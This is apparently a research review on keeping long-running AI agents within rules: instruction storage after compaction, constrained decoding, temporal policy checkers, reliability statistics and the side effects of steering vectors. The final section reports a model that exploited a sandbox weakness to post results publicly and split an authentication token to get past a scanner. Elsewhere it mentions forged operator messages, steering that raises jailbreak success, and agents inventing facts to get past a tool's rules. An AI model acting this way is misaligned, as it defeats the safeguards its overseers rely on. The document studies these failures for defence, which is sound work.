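Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply. With the full description, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next if the software had sent a reminder in between, and fell by 5.2 points if it had not. The 5.2-point fall includes the steep decline at the start, but the difference suggests that the effect of a single reminder does not last long. The study did not test leaving reminders in the transcript, where they could keep influencing the model but would also take up space.

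Agents may be harder to correct than chatbots because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, goal drift can develop through a series of actions that each seem reasonable. The paper's method therefore trains a separate agent to watch the run, recognise drift and write corrections.

### Storing instructions separately

Software can preserve the rules by storing them outside the summary and adding them back each time. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read every user message and copy any lasting instructions into a list, which the software then attached to each summary. More than 90% of instructions survived. Accuracy on two-option questions about what the agent should do rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

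The model read only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a project file or a tool result. It would also have to distinguish lasting rules from parts of the current request.

Chen's version puts the exact text of each rule back into the context after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. It also did not make the three models tested on permitted actions too cautious: they completed 99% of those actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the ordinary context. But when a forged message claimed to come from the operator and to replace the stored rules, the violation rate rose from 0% to 17%, because the model had no reliable way to tell who had written the message.

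Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, built separate storage into a chat system based on Mistral-7B. One part of the memory holds lasting instructions and always goes at the start of the context. Another holds the conversation. From the conversation, the system retrieves only what seems relevant to the latest message, and it compresses the model's longer replies. Instruction-following was scored out of 10:

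| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Mistral-7B | 5.76 |
| Compressed replies | 7.37 |
| Compressed replies and retrieval | 1.95 |
| Compressed replies, retrieval and stored instructions | 8.18 |

Much of the gap between 1.95 and 8.18 comes from a problem that retrieval created, so the gap overstates how much the instruction store helps. When the question is about sport, a search for relevant text discards a rule to start every reply with the letter O, because the rule has nothing to do with sport. The full system gained 2.4 points over the ordinary model, and compressing the replies alone gained 1.6.

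Long-term memory also needs to preserve restrictions on how information may be used. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which memory systems merged older notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of system and model, the merged note kept a claim but lost the restrictions on how the agent could use it. Storing each note with a label recording its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

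### When the agent still has the rule

Agents can break a rule even when it is in their context. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) put 12 open models in simulated workplaces. In one condition, prompts and software pushed the models to keep going until they finished the task, which led to more rule violations. Agents also broke rules they found in the work environment more often than the same rules stated by the user. In most cases, they had read the rule and written it down before breaking it, so a better memory would not have prevented those violations. The benchmark used one agent framework and no proprietary models, so the results may not apply to the most capable agents.

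Some newer benchmarks follow coding agents over several turns. *Harness-IF* (2026) checks compliance with 256 rules across 60 multi-turn coding tasks. It scores each rule separately, so it records a violation even when the program works. It can also place the same rule in the system prompt, a tool description, a project file or a user message to measure the effect of its position.

*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tests 13 coding agents on tasks of 5 to 15 rounds in one continuous session. It also tests individual rounds after resetting the files to a correct state, which removes the agent's earlier mistakes. The two scores are not directly comparable, because an agent gets four attempts at the continuous version and one at each separate round. The benchmark checks only whether the code works, but a similar reset would suit tests of rule-following. An experimenter could replace an agent's transcript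 with one that obeys every rule, let the agent continue, and see how many of its late violations disappear.

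## Decoding constraints across a sequence of tool calls

*Unfinished-Bench* found agents breaking rules that they had read and written down. A decoding constraint avoids that problem because a separate program removes the forbidden tokens without relying on the model to apply the rule. The program enforces the constraint exactly at any point in a run, but it can enforce only what the developer can express as a rule about tokens.

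### How masking works

The developer first describes a valid tool call, usually with a JSON schema, which lists the call's fields and the values each may take, or a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text. As *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes, the program then updates its position in the grammar after each token and builds the mask, which marks every token in the vocabulary as legal or illegal.

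In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, slightly simplified, the new probability of a token x is

p′(x) = p(x) / Z if x is legal, and 0 otherwise

where p(x) is the model's own probability and Z is the total probability of all legal tokens.

Suppose a file-handling agent has started a tool call and has to name a tool from a schema that leaves out `delete_file`. Here Z is 0.4.

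| Next tool name | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_file` | 60% | 0% |
| `move_file` | 25% | 62.5% |
| `read_file` | 10% | 25% |
| `list_files` | 5% | 12.5% |

Real tool names often span several tokens, so the program repeats the check at each one.

The mask restricts the agent's actions without changing the model's underlying preferences. A low Z means that the model put most of its probability on illegal tokens, so a developer could log Z during a run as a warning sign. If the schema requires a tool call at every step, the mask also forces the agent to act when the model would otherwise have asked the user a question. The schema for an unattended agent therefore needs a legal way to ask or stop.

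### The same rule at step 1,000

For a fixed schema, the mask depends only on the schema and the part of the call already written, so earlier text cannot weaken it, however long the run, and compaction cannot delete it.

The persistence ratio can even rise. Suppose an unconstrained agent would call `delete_file` in 2% of its actions at the start of a run and in 10% by step 1,000. The mask reduces the rate to zero at both points, so its effect grows from 2 percentage points to 10, and R(1,000) is 5.

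All this assumes that the program constraining the output, called an engine, enforces the schema the developer wrote. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on nearly 10,000 real schemas in January 2025. On function-call schemas, Llama-3.2-1B produced valid output for 90% without an engine and for 93–96% with one, depending on which of the four open-source engines was used. On a set of much larger schemas, it produced valid output for 13% without an engine and 41% with the best one. OpenAI's engine accepted only 9% of those larger schemas but enforced every one it accepted.

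Engines have probably improved since then, but the kinds of failure still matter. An engine can be too strict and block valid output, or too loose and let invalid output through. In the official JSON Schema test suite, the XGrammar engine was too loose at least once in 38 of 45 categories, compared with 1 for Guidance. If an engine ignored the part of a schema that restricts file paths, it would not enforce that restriction at any step of the run.

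Enforcing a schema can slow generation down or speed it up, depending on the engine. On the function-call schemas, Llama-3.1-8B took about 15 milliseconds per token without an engine, about 30 with each of two other engines, and about 6 with Guidance, which fills in tokens directly where the schema leaves only one option.

### Legal calls that do harm

Suppose the file-handling agent may delete files, but only in a folder called `tmp`. The mask forces every path in a deletion to begin with `tmp/`. Asked to free up disk space, the agent makes two calls:

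1. `move_file("thesis.docx", "tmp/thesis.docx")`
2. `delete_file("tmp/thesis.docx")`

The constraint allows both calls, but together they destroy the thesis. The agent could also have used `write_file` to replace the contents with an empty string. If it has a tool that runs any command, the restriction on `delete_file` hardly matters.

A single legal call can also be a mistake, such as deleting `tmp/final.docx` when the user meant `tmp/draft.docx`. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) also warns that its method could help produce malicious tool calls with valid syntax.

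Banning words has a similar weakness. Nguyen and colleagues had models classify film reviews while a mask blocked the labels "Positive" and "Negative", leaving them to choose from ten alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, so it could still express most of its judgements. The team calls the result promising for content filtering, but it also suggests that a model can express a forbidden meaning in permitted words.

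### Choosing the wrong function

*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) measured how often models choose the wrong tool from a valid list. Each of 200 tasks offered two to four functions, and the model could reason for a fixed number of tokens before making its call. In the constrained version, software scored each available function name and inserted the most probable one, and the model then filled in the arguments.

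The constraint prevented invented function names by design. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the wrong available function in 24.5% of tasks, compared with 30.5% when it wrote the name freely. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 9.5% with the constraint and 16.0% without it. Reasoning for 32 tokens almost eliminated these errors with or without the constraint. The table shows the share of calls that were entirely correct.

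| Reasoning | 1.5B, free | 1.5B, constrained | 7B, free | 7B, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 47.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 63.5% |
| 256 tokens | 25.0% | 58.0% | 18.0% | 33.5% |

The constraint helped the 1.5B model most after 256 tokens of reasoning. Without it, that model invented function names in 2.5% of tasks after 32 tokens of reasoning and in 18% after 256. This fits the idea that a fixed rule becomes more useful as the preceding text grows, but the 7B model gained less from the constraint after 256 tokens (15.5 points) than with no reasoning (18 points). Even 256 tokens is far shorter than an agent run, and every task involved a single call.

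The 7B model's drop from 82.5% to 63.5% after 32 tokens came entirely from wrong arguments. Qi attributes the drop to the inserted text, which put the model in a state it would not have reached by itself. That explanation works only if the inserted text differs from what the model would have written, because identical tokens produce identical keys and values whether the model generates or reads them. With a prompt that made it name its function before reasoning, the model scored 83.0% and invented no function names in the 200 tasks, though a prompt cannot guarantee that it never will.

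### Do constraints make models reason worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reason worse when they have to write in a format such as JSON. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single token, and a model with a fixed number of layers can do only limited computation in one step. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that is too little to decide in general whether a path connects two points in a directed graph. The same kind of model can solve the problem if it is allowed to write out intermediate steps.

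Their remedy is a grammar with room for reasoning:

output → reasoning, then answer

CRANE lets the model reason in free text and constrains decoding only for the answer. It improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over both unconstrained and fully constrained decoding on tests of symbolic maths and logic.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking itself does no damage. Hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed, and let Y be the correct answer, written in T tokens. If the mask permits Y, its probability becomes

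P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

If the mask allows the correct answer, constrained decoding divides that answer's probability by the product of the Z values, where each Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens at that step. No Z is greater than 1, so the probability rises or stays the same. For instance, if the product is 0.8, a 50% chance of the correct answer becomes 62.5%. If the mask excludes the correct answer, its probability is zero.

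An October 2026 study compared free and masked decoding on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt and required format for both. Some masks enforced only the format. Others also enforced validity, using what could be inferred about the answer from the task. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names, so the validity mask allowed only four-letter answers.

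| Model and output style | Free | Format mask | Format and validity mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, free reasoning then JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, free reasoning then JSON | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, free reasoning then JSON | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning inside JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |

The largest gain from validity alone was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama3-8B. In one case, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a correctly but then answered "oya". The mask prevented it from stopping at three letters, and it wrote "oyaa".

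The biggest gains from a format mask partly reflect strict scoring. On school maths problems, Gemma2-9B scored 0% when it reasoned freely inside JSON and 86.7% with both masks, but only 0.2% of its free replies counted as readable. The scoring rejected even correct JSON inside a Markdown code block, which many programs would accept. Geng and colleagues found smaller changes when they tested Llama-3.1-8B on a similar set of tasks. The model's accuracy on school maths rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

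The output format still affects accuracy. With both masks on, Qwen3-1.7B got 9.8% of the four-name problems right when it reasoned inside JSON and 65.2% when it reasoned in ordinary text first. The gap was nearly as wide without masks (0% and 54.2%), so the masks did not cause it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the prompt, as does an earlier 2026 paper, *The Format Tax*.

CRANE and the newer results are compatible. A mask hurts accuracy if it stops the model from writing out its working, but usually helps if it covers only the final answer. Most agents can reason in free text before a tool call, so masking the call should do little harm to accuracy. Dictating the reasoning is riskier. Forcing Qwen3.5-4B to begin with "Let's think step by step" lowered its score on competition maths by 6.6 points, although the same opening generally helped other models.

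### Making tokens less likely instead of forbidding them

Some rules are too vague for a grammar. A softer approach has a separate model give each candidate token a safety score s(x), and then adjusts the probabilities:

p′(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(β × s(x))

Here β sets the strength of the adjustment. Unlike with a mask, the outcome still depends partly on the model's original probabilities. Suppose β × s(x) is −3 for a token that starts a deletion and 0 for every other token. If the model assigns the deletion token a probability of 10%, the adjustment lowers it to 0.55%. If the transcript has raised that probability to 90% by step 200, the same adjustment lowers it only to 31%.

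A 0.55% risk of deletion per decision also adds up to a 67% chance of at least one deletion over 200 independent decisions. The scoring model could also become less accurate as the context grows, like the probes tested by Kramár and colleagues.

Other methods adjust only the first few tokens of a reply. This can work in chat, where a reply that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one. Similarly, in Pinto's steering experiment on a short agent run, steering only until the first tool result had nearly the full effect on refusals. But an agent that reads a malicious web page at step 150 faces a new decision long after the adjustment to its first reply has ended.

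Restarting the adjustment at every step helps only if it covers the tokens that name the tool or file. A tool call often begins with fixed punctuation and field names, which can take up the first few tokens, the only ones the adjustment covers. If the model reasons before the call, the adjustment ends even further from those names.

Reweighting can also push an agent towards something it still has to do. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, combine a mask on forbidden calls with a boost for calls that move the task forward:

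p′(x) ∝ p(x) + η × b

This control gets stronger the longer the agent delays the required call. η is set to 0.5, and the counter b starts at 1 and rises with each step of delay. If the model gives the call a 2% chance and the software boosts nothing else, the control raises that chance to 35% at b = 1 and 72% at b = 5.

### Rules about the order of calls

To save the thesis in the earlier example, the software has to consider several calls together. One suitable rule is that the agent may delete a file only if the user has agreed to it earlier in the run:

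delete(file) at step t ⇒ there is a step s < t at which the user approved deleting that file

The approval has to name the file, or permission to delete one file would cover all of them. Even then, a "yes" at step 3 would allow the deletion at step 900, after the agent had added new work to the file. To prevent this, the developer could require an approval more recent than the file's last edit.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules while the model writes a call. Agent-C keeps its own record of every call, its result and the relevant state of the tools. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, adds the proposed call to this record and checks whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C has the model rewrite part or all of the call. After a set number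 of failures, it reports an error. The paper proves that any tool call Agent-C returns keeps the record within the rules.

The tests used customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. One rule required the agent to identify a customer before looking up an order. The table shows how often agents followed the policy, and how often they also completed the task.

| Model and setting | Followed policy | Followed policy and completed task |
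|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |

In another 17 retail tasks, a simulated user tried to get the agent to break the rules. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, adding Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 24% to 100% and lowered the share that carried out the user's harmful goal from 29% to 0%.

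The 100% scores are a result of the design, because Agent-C enforces the same policy that defines success. They don't measure harms that the policy leaves out. Agent-C also assumes that no other program changes the data while it checks a call, which may not hold in a shared database.

Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without it, an increase of 44%. The solver reuses earlier work, but it has to account for every earlier call, so checks could become slower in very long runs.

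Providers of closed models do not reveal the probability of every token, so for those models Agent-C checks the finished call and has the model generate another if it breaks a rule. This is equally strict but less efficient. With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 37% of retail tasks and wrote about 600 tokens per turn this way, compared with 42% and 359 tokens with token-level control. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that also rejects choices that break its rules, one of which bars an agent from using test data during training.

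### Required steps and blocked agents

A system that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck. In one flight-booking task, a judge model called DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it misread the rules. Anand and colleagues designed MENTOR to suggest a permitted next step whenever it blocks something. MENTOR also tracks duties, such as archiving a report, and prevents the agent from finishing until they are done.

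MENTOR checks the content of a call as well as its order. When a booking tool rejected a request with the message that business class requires an urgent need, unprotected agents often made one up. MENTOR allows the booking only if the user's original request mentioned such a need.

A task counted as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. In a set of healthcare tasks, Llama-3.1-8B passed none without MENTOR, 85% when MENTOR checked finished calls and sent written advice, and 59% when MENTOR also masked and boosted tokens. The version without token control did better for all four open models, in both healthcare and banking. Much of the benefit in these tests therefore came from blocking bad calls and explaining what to do instead, which does not require control over individual tokens. But on four other sets of tasks, Llama often did not follow the written advice, and token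 control raised its pass rate from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

MENTOR's checks also rely on language models. One translates the written manual into formal rules, and compliance dropped when weaker models did this. Another labels the user's request and any tool results in plain language, so that the rules can refer to them. Wrong labels can do harm even when the rules are enforced perfectly at every step. In one set of tasks, Qwen3-8B passed all three attempts on 80% when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but on only 2–7% with five open models that the team had not trained to label. Without MENTOR, it had passed all five attempts, a stricter test, on 33%.

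Labelling with GPT-4.1 cost at most 1.2 cents per task. Checking finished calls added little time, but controlling tokens during decoding raised Llama's time per call from 0.6 to 2.3 seconds in one set of tasks.

None of these experiments comes close to a run of hundreds of steps. In the main MENTOR tests, agents averaged between 2 and 28 proposed calls per task, with a limit of 40. After 25 calls, MENTOR still enforced its prohibitions, but it no longer stopped agents from ending the task before they had done everything the manual required.

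## How much safety can rest on these controls

Safety rests on a control when the argument that a system is acceptably safe would fail if the control failed. Suppose a company lets an agent tidy its files overnight. If the company thinks this is safe because a steering vector makes the agent ask before deleting anything, safety rests on the vector. If the agent instead works on a copy and a person approves the changes in the morning, the vector could fail completely and the company would lose only some time. The company needs much stronger evidence that the vector works in the first case than in the second.

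### Failure over many steps

In a long run, a control that bears weight has to work at every step where it matters. If it fails with probability p at each of n independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate per step | 20 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 1% | 10% |

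A control that fails on 0.1% of turns would look excellent in a 20-turn chat test, where 98% of conversations would contain no failure. Over 1,000 steps, the same control would fail at least once in 63% of runs. Lowering that to 1% of runs would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 steps.

Showing that a control is this reliable takes a lot of testing. If the true failure rate per step is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N steps is (1 − p)ᴺ. An experimenter can rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which happens at about N = 3/p. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means 300,000 steps without a failure. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 470,000 steps in total.

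Only steps at which the control could fail should count towards n. An agent might have a reason to delete a file at 20 of its 1,000 steps, and a 0.1% failure rate at those steps would then affect only 2% of runs. Keeping failures to 1% of runs requires a rate of about 1 in 2,000 per decision, and showing that rate takes 6,000 decisions without a failure. At 20 decisions per run, that is still 300 full runs.

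Existing tests are much smaller because they were designed to measure average effects. Xenos and colleagues scored 600 replies per method in their 20-turn test. Even if none of the 600 had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 0.5% per reply. At that rate, at least one failure in 1,000 replies would be almost certain.

### When failures come together

Failures in a real run are rarely independent. Suppose a control works perfectly in 99% of 1,000-step runs but fails at a tenth of the steps in the other 1%, perhaps because the software never loaded it properly. The average failure rate is 0.1% per step. If failures were independent, about 63% of runs would contain at least one at that rate, but here only 1% do. Each of those runs contains about 100 failures, however, so a bad run could do much more harm.

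Clustering also makes the number of test steps a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. An experimenter could collect 300,000 steps from 300 runs of 1,000 steps or from 10 runs of 30,000. If 1% of runs are bad, a sample of 300 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one bad run, but a sample of 10 has only a 10% chance. With full-length runs, the experimenter can count the runs that contain a failure. This method requires the runs to be independent of each other, but not the steps within a run.

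The failure rate per step may also rise during a run. In a hypothetical case, it climbs steadily from 1 in 100,000 at the first step to 1 in 1,000 at the thousandth. A test of only the first ten steps, even if repeated enough times to measure the rate accurately, would predict failures in 1.4% of full runs, when the correct figure is 40%.

Failures can also cluster across agents. If a company runs 10,000 agents with the same model, steering vector and prompt, one software update could disable the vector in all of them on the same day. An average failure rate would not show how many agents could fail at once.

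### Tested length and deployed length

The table gives some of the longest tests of each control described so far.

| Control | Test | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Chat with Qwen3-8B | 20 turns, at most 6,000 tokens written |
| Steering vector | Household tasks with 4B and 8B models | up to 50 turns |
| System prompt | Simulated trading with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 64 steps and 100,000 tokens |
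| Decoding constraint | Office tasks with MENTOR | up to 40 proposed calls |

Agents can already run for much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may act over "hours, days, or even weeks". One of the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues collected had 9,643 steps, about 190 times as many as the longest household task.

The best-known measure of task length is based on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's running time, which may be minutes or days.

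A 10-hour horizon doesn't correspond to any fixed number of steps. A model can write a program in one step that would take a person all morning, then spend 30 steps on a missing software package that a person would install in a minute. How far back the system prompt is in the context, and how many times the software has added a steering vector, depend on steps, tokens and compactions, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

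The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

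The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

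Time horizons matter for safety tests mainly because they keep growing, so a test that is long enough today may soon be too short. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A long horizon does not show that a model works safely. It also requires success only half the time, a far lower standard than one failure in 100,000 steps.

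### Side effects of always-on steering

A steering vector that works perfectly on its target can still make an agent less safe in other ways. If the vector is always on, any side effect is present at every step, including the many where the agent would have behaved well without it.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such effects with 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each vector had one of three purposes: to suppress refusals, to reduce false or unsupported claims, or to reduce bias. They then scored the steered models on everything the vector was not meant to change and combined the changes into one number, which they call entanglement:

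entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Averaged over methods and datasets, entanglement was about 5% on two of the models and above 10% on Llama-3.1-8B for the worst-affected aspects of safety. An average can hide a large change in a single score. If steering moves one of 16 scores by 20 points and doesn't change the others, entanglement is only 5 points.

Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% throughout. Social behaviours such as flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation worsened most, by up to 76%. Vectors meant to reduce false claims also shifted the models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. A developer who checked a steered agent only on reasoning tests would probably miss these social and political changes.

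Much of the damage came from vectors that suppress refusals, which nobody would use as a safety control. Siu and colleagues left out the opposite vector because it tends to make a model refuse everything. But vectors meant to improve behavior also had bad side effects. When the team steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it was given, the model became more biased, made worse moral judgements and complied with more harmful requests. These side effects appeared even when the team steered only on prompts that met a condition.

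Conditional steering generally reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. It worked badly for bias because the prompts that needed steering looked too much like ordinary ones and the condition triggered too often. Herbster and colleagues also point out that the benchmark does not check whether the steered text is coherent.

Refusals seem especially fragile. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of several open-weight models and made harmful requests, all of which the models had refused without steering. The steered models complied with 2–27% of the requests, depending on the model and the request. The later conference version lowers that range to 1–13% and reports similar harm from steering with sparse autoencoder features for harmless concepts.

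Most of these vectors were at least as long as the activation they were added to, whereas many steering methods add only a small fraction of that length, so the rates may overstate the danger of weaker steering. But in the same tests, a vector that weakened refusal of one request usually didn't affect another, so a developer can't show that a vector is safe by trying a handful of harmful requests.

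Steering vectors with an ordinary business purpose can also make models easier to jailbreak. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors for following requests more readily, or for writing JSON, made jailbreaks considerably more successful. The vectors made the opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the model's representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards "self-awareness" raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Adding simple jailbreak prompts raised it to 80%.

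A steering vector can also carry over problems from the data used to compute it. Developers have known since 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that steering can transfer this effect to a model whose weights have not changed. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, computed a vector from the resulting change in activations, and added it to the original models' activations. The table shows how often each model gave harmful, coherent replies to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

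| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

The steered models did worse than the fine-tuned ones in every case. The team steered only the prompt and the first few tokens of each reply, so the effect on the reply outlasted the steering. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code produced no comparable increase. The result is therefore a warning about the data used to build vectors. Cao and colleagues say it does not make all steering unsafe.

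A developer who tests too few steering strengths could easily miss that a vector is harmful. In one series on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of replies that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.3% at the lowest strength to 37% at a moderate one, then fell to 0% at the highest. It fell because the model was producing mostly nonsense, with only 4 of 313 replies coherent. A developer who tested only the lowest and highest strengths would have concluded that the vector was harmless.

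None of these studies measured side effects over a long agent run, where even small ones could matter. Suppose steering adds one percentage point to the chance that an agent follows a harmful instruction, and the agent comes across 100 such instructions in emails and web pages. If the attempts are independent, the added risk alone gives a 63% chance that it follows at least one. Cao and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations should cover the deployed steering as well as the weights, and *Steering Externalities* recommends deliberately attacking steered systems before release.

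### The case for a continuous safety net

Supporters of always-on steering can argue that it covers failures other defences miss. Herbster and colleagues note that filters on prompts and outputs look for malicious requests, so they can miss a model that misbehaves without one. Training against a threat requires developers to know about it in advance. Steering acts on the model's internal state, so the same honesty vector can help whether a hostile prompt, bad training data or the incentives of a game caused the dishonesty.

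Steering can also continue for as long as the model generates text. Herbster and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which leaves the rest less protected. Lu and colleagues similarly argue that training ties models only loosely to their default persona. A steering vector isn't part of the context, so neither compaction nor instructions on a malicious web page can remove it.

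This case is strong enough to justify steering as an extra protection. Activation capping reduced harmful replies to hostile prompts by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores. If a control cut an agent's failure rate in the same proportion, from 0.1% to 0.04% per step, the chance of a failure within 1,000 steps would fall from 63% to 33%. That is a substantial improvement, but a system with a 33% chance of failure would still not be safe.

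Getting from 63% to 1% would take about a hundredfold reduction, and no steering result comes close to that. Developers would also need to know that the effect holds for thousands of steps and that the side effects are tolerable. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, describe getting capping ready for production as an open challenge. Anthropic's brief plan to steer Fable 5 covered only a narrow set of cases.

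Other ways to control a model may work better than steering. Herbster and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which prompting and fine-tuning outperformed steering. Their own results suggest that steering is most useful when the prompt is adversarial and the developer can't rely on prompting to control the model.

### The case for research and auditing only

An auditor can use steering even if it doesn't work every time, because the auditor can repeat the attempt and needs only one success. If a vector reveals a model's hidden behaviour in only 20% of attempts, twenty independent attempts have about a 99% chance of revealing it at least once. In deployment, repetition is dangerous because even a small failure rate can lead to a failure over many uses.

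Mistakes also do less harm, because the runs are short, people read the output, and nothing the steered model writes has to reach a customer or a database. If steering damages the text, a researcher notices and lowers the strength, and a false lead wastes only an afternoon. This use already has direct support from the AuditBench tests, where steering roughly doubled the rate at which an investigator agent uncovered hidden behaviours.

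The same research can help a deployed agent without changing its activations. Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring the projection on the Assistant Axis during a run to detect when the model is leaving its usual persona. A false alarm would then pause the run or call a person, whereas a false trigger in conditional steering changes what the model writes. They also mention steering during training, which would remove the need to steer the model while it runs.

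Steering can mislead an audit, however, because a steered model can do things the unsteered model never would, as the insecure-code vectors show. An auditor therefore has to confirm any finding without steering. Limiting steering to audits would also give up whatever protection it offers in deployment. The measured benefit is large for hostile system prompts and for models that drift in emotional conversations, and a developer may reasonably prefer an imperfect safeguard to none.

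### The case for one layer among several

Prompts and decoding constraints fail in different ways, so when developers combine them with access limits, backups and monitoring, each can cover some of the others' gaps. If three controls each fail in 1% of runs and their failures are independent, all three fail in one run in a million.

The one-in-a-million failure rate assumes that the three controls fail independently. If one event can disable all three, the joint failure rate could be as high as 1%. For instance, a compaction that drops a rule would defeat both a prompt and a monitor that reads the rule from the same summary. A permission check that runs outside the model and has its own copy of the rule would still work.

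OpenAI's account of an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods shows both why layered controls are needed and how a model can get past them. In one test, while only a small number of staff had access, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the task's own instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

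In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token to look for other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them at runtime, so the complete token never appeared in the text the scanner checked. It openly wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A token mask that banned the same string would probably have the same weakness.

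OpenAI paused access and rebuilt the safeguards around what it calls "defense in depth". It turned the incidents into new evaluations, gave users more ability to inspect a session, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause it. The company had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay aligned for longer. Monitoring serves as a backup to that training. OpenAI's account does not mention steering vectors.

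OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out before it ran. In the several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. These results support the general design, but they come from the company's own account of limited internal use, which gives no failure rates, so they don't show how far the design can be relied on.

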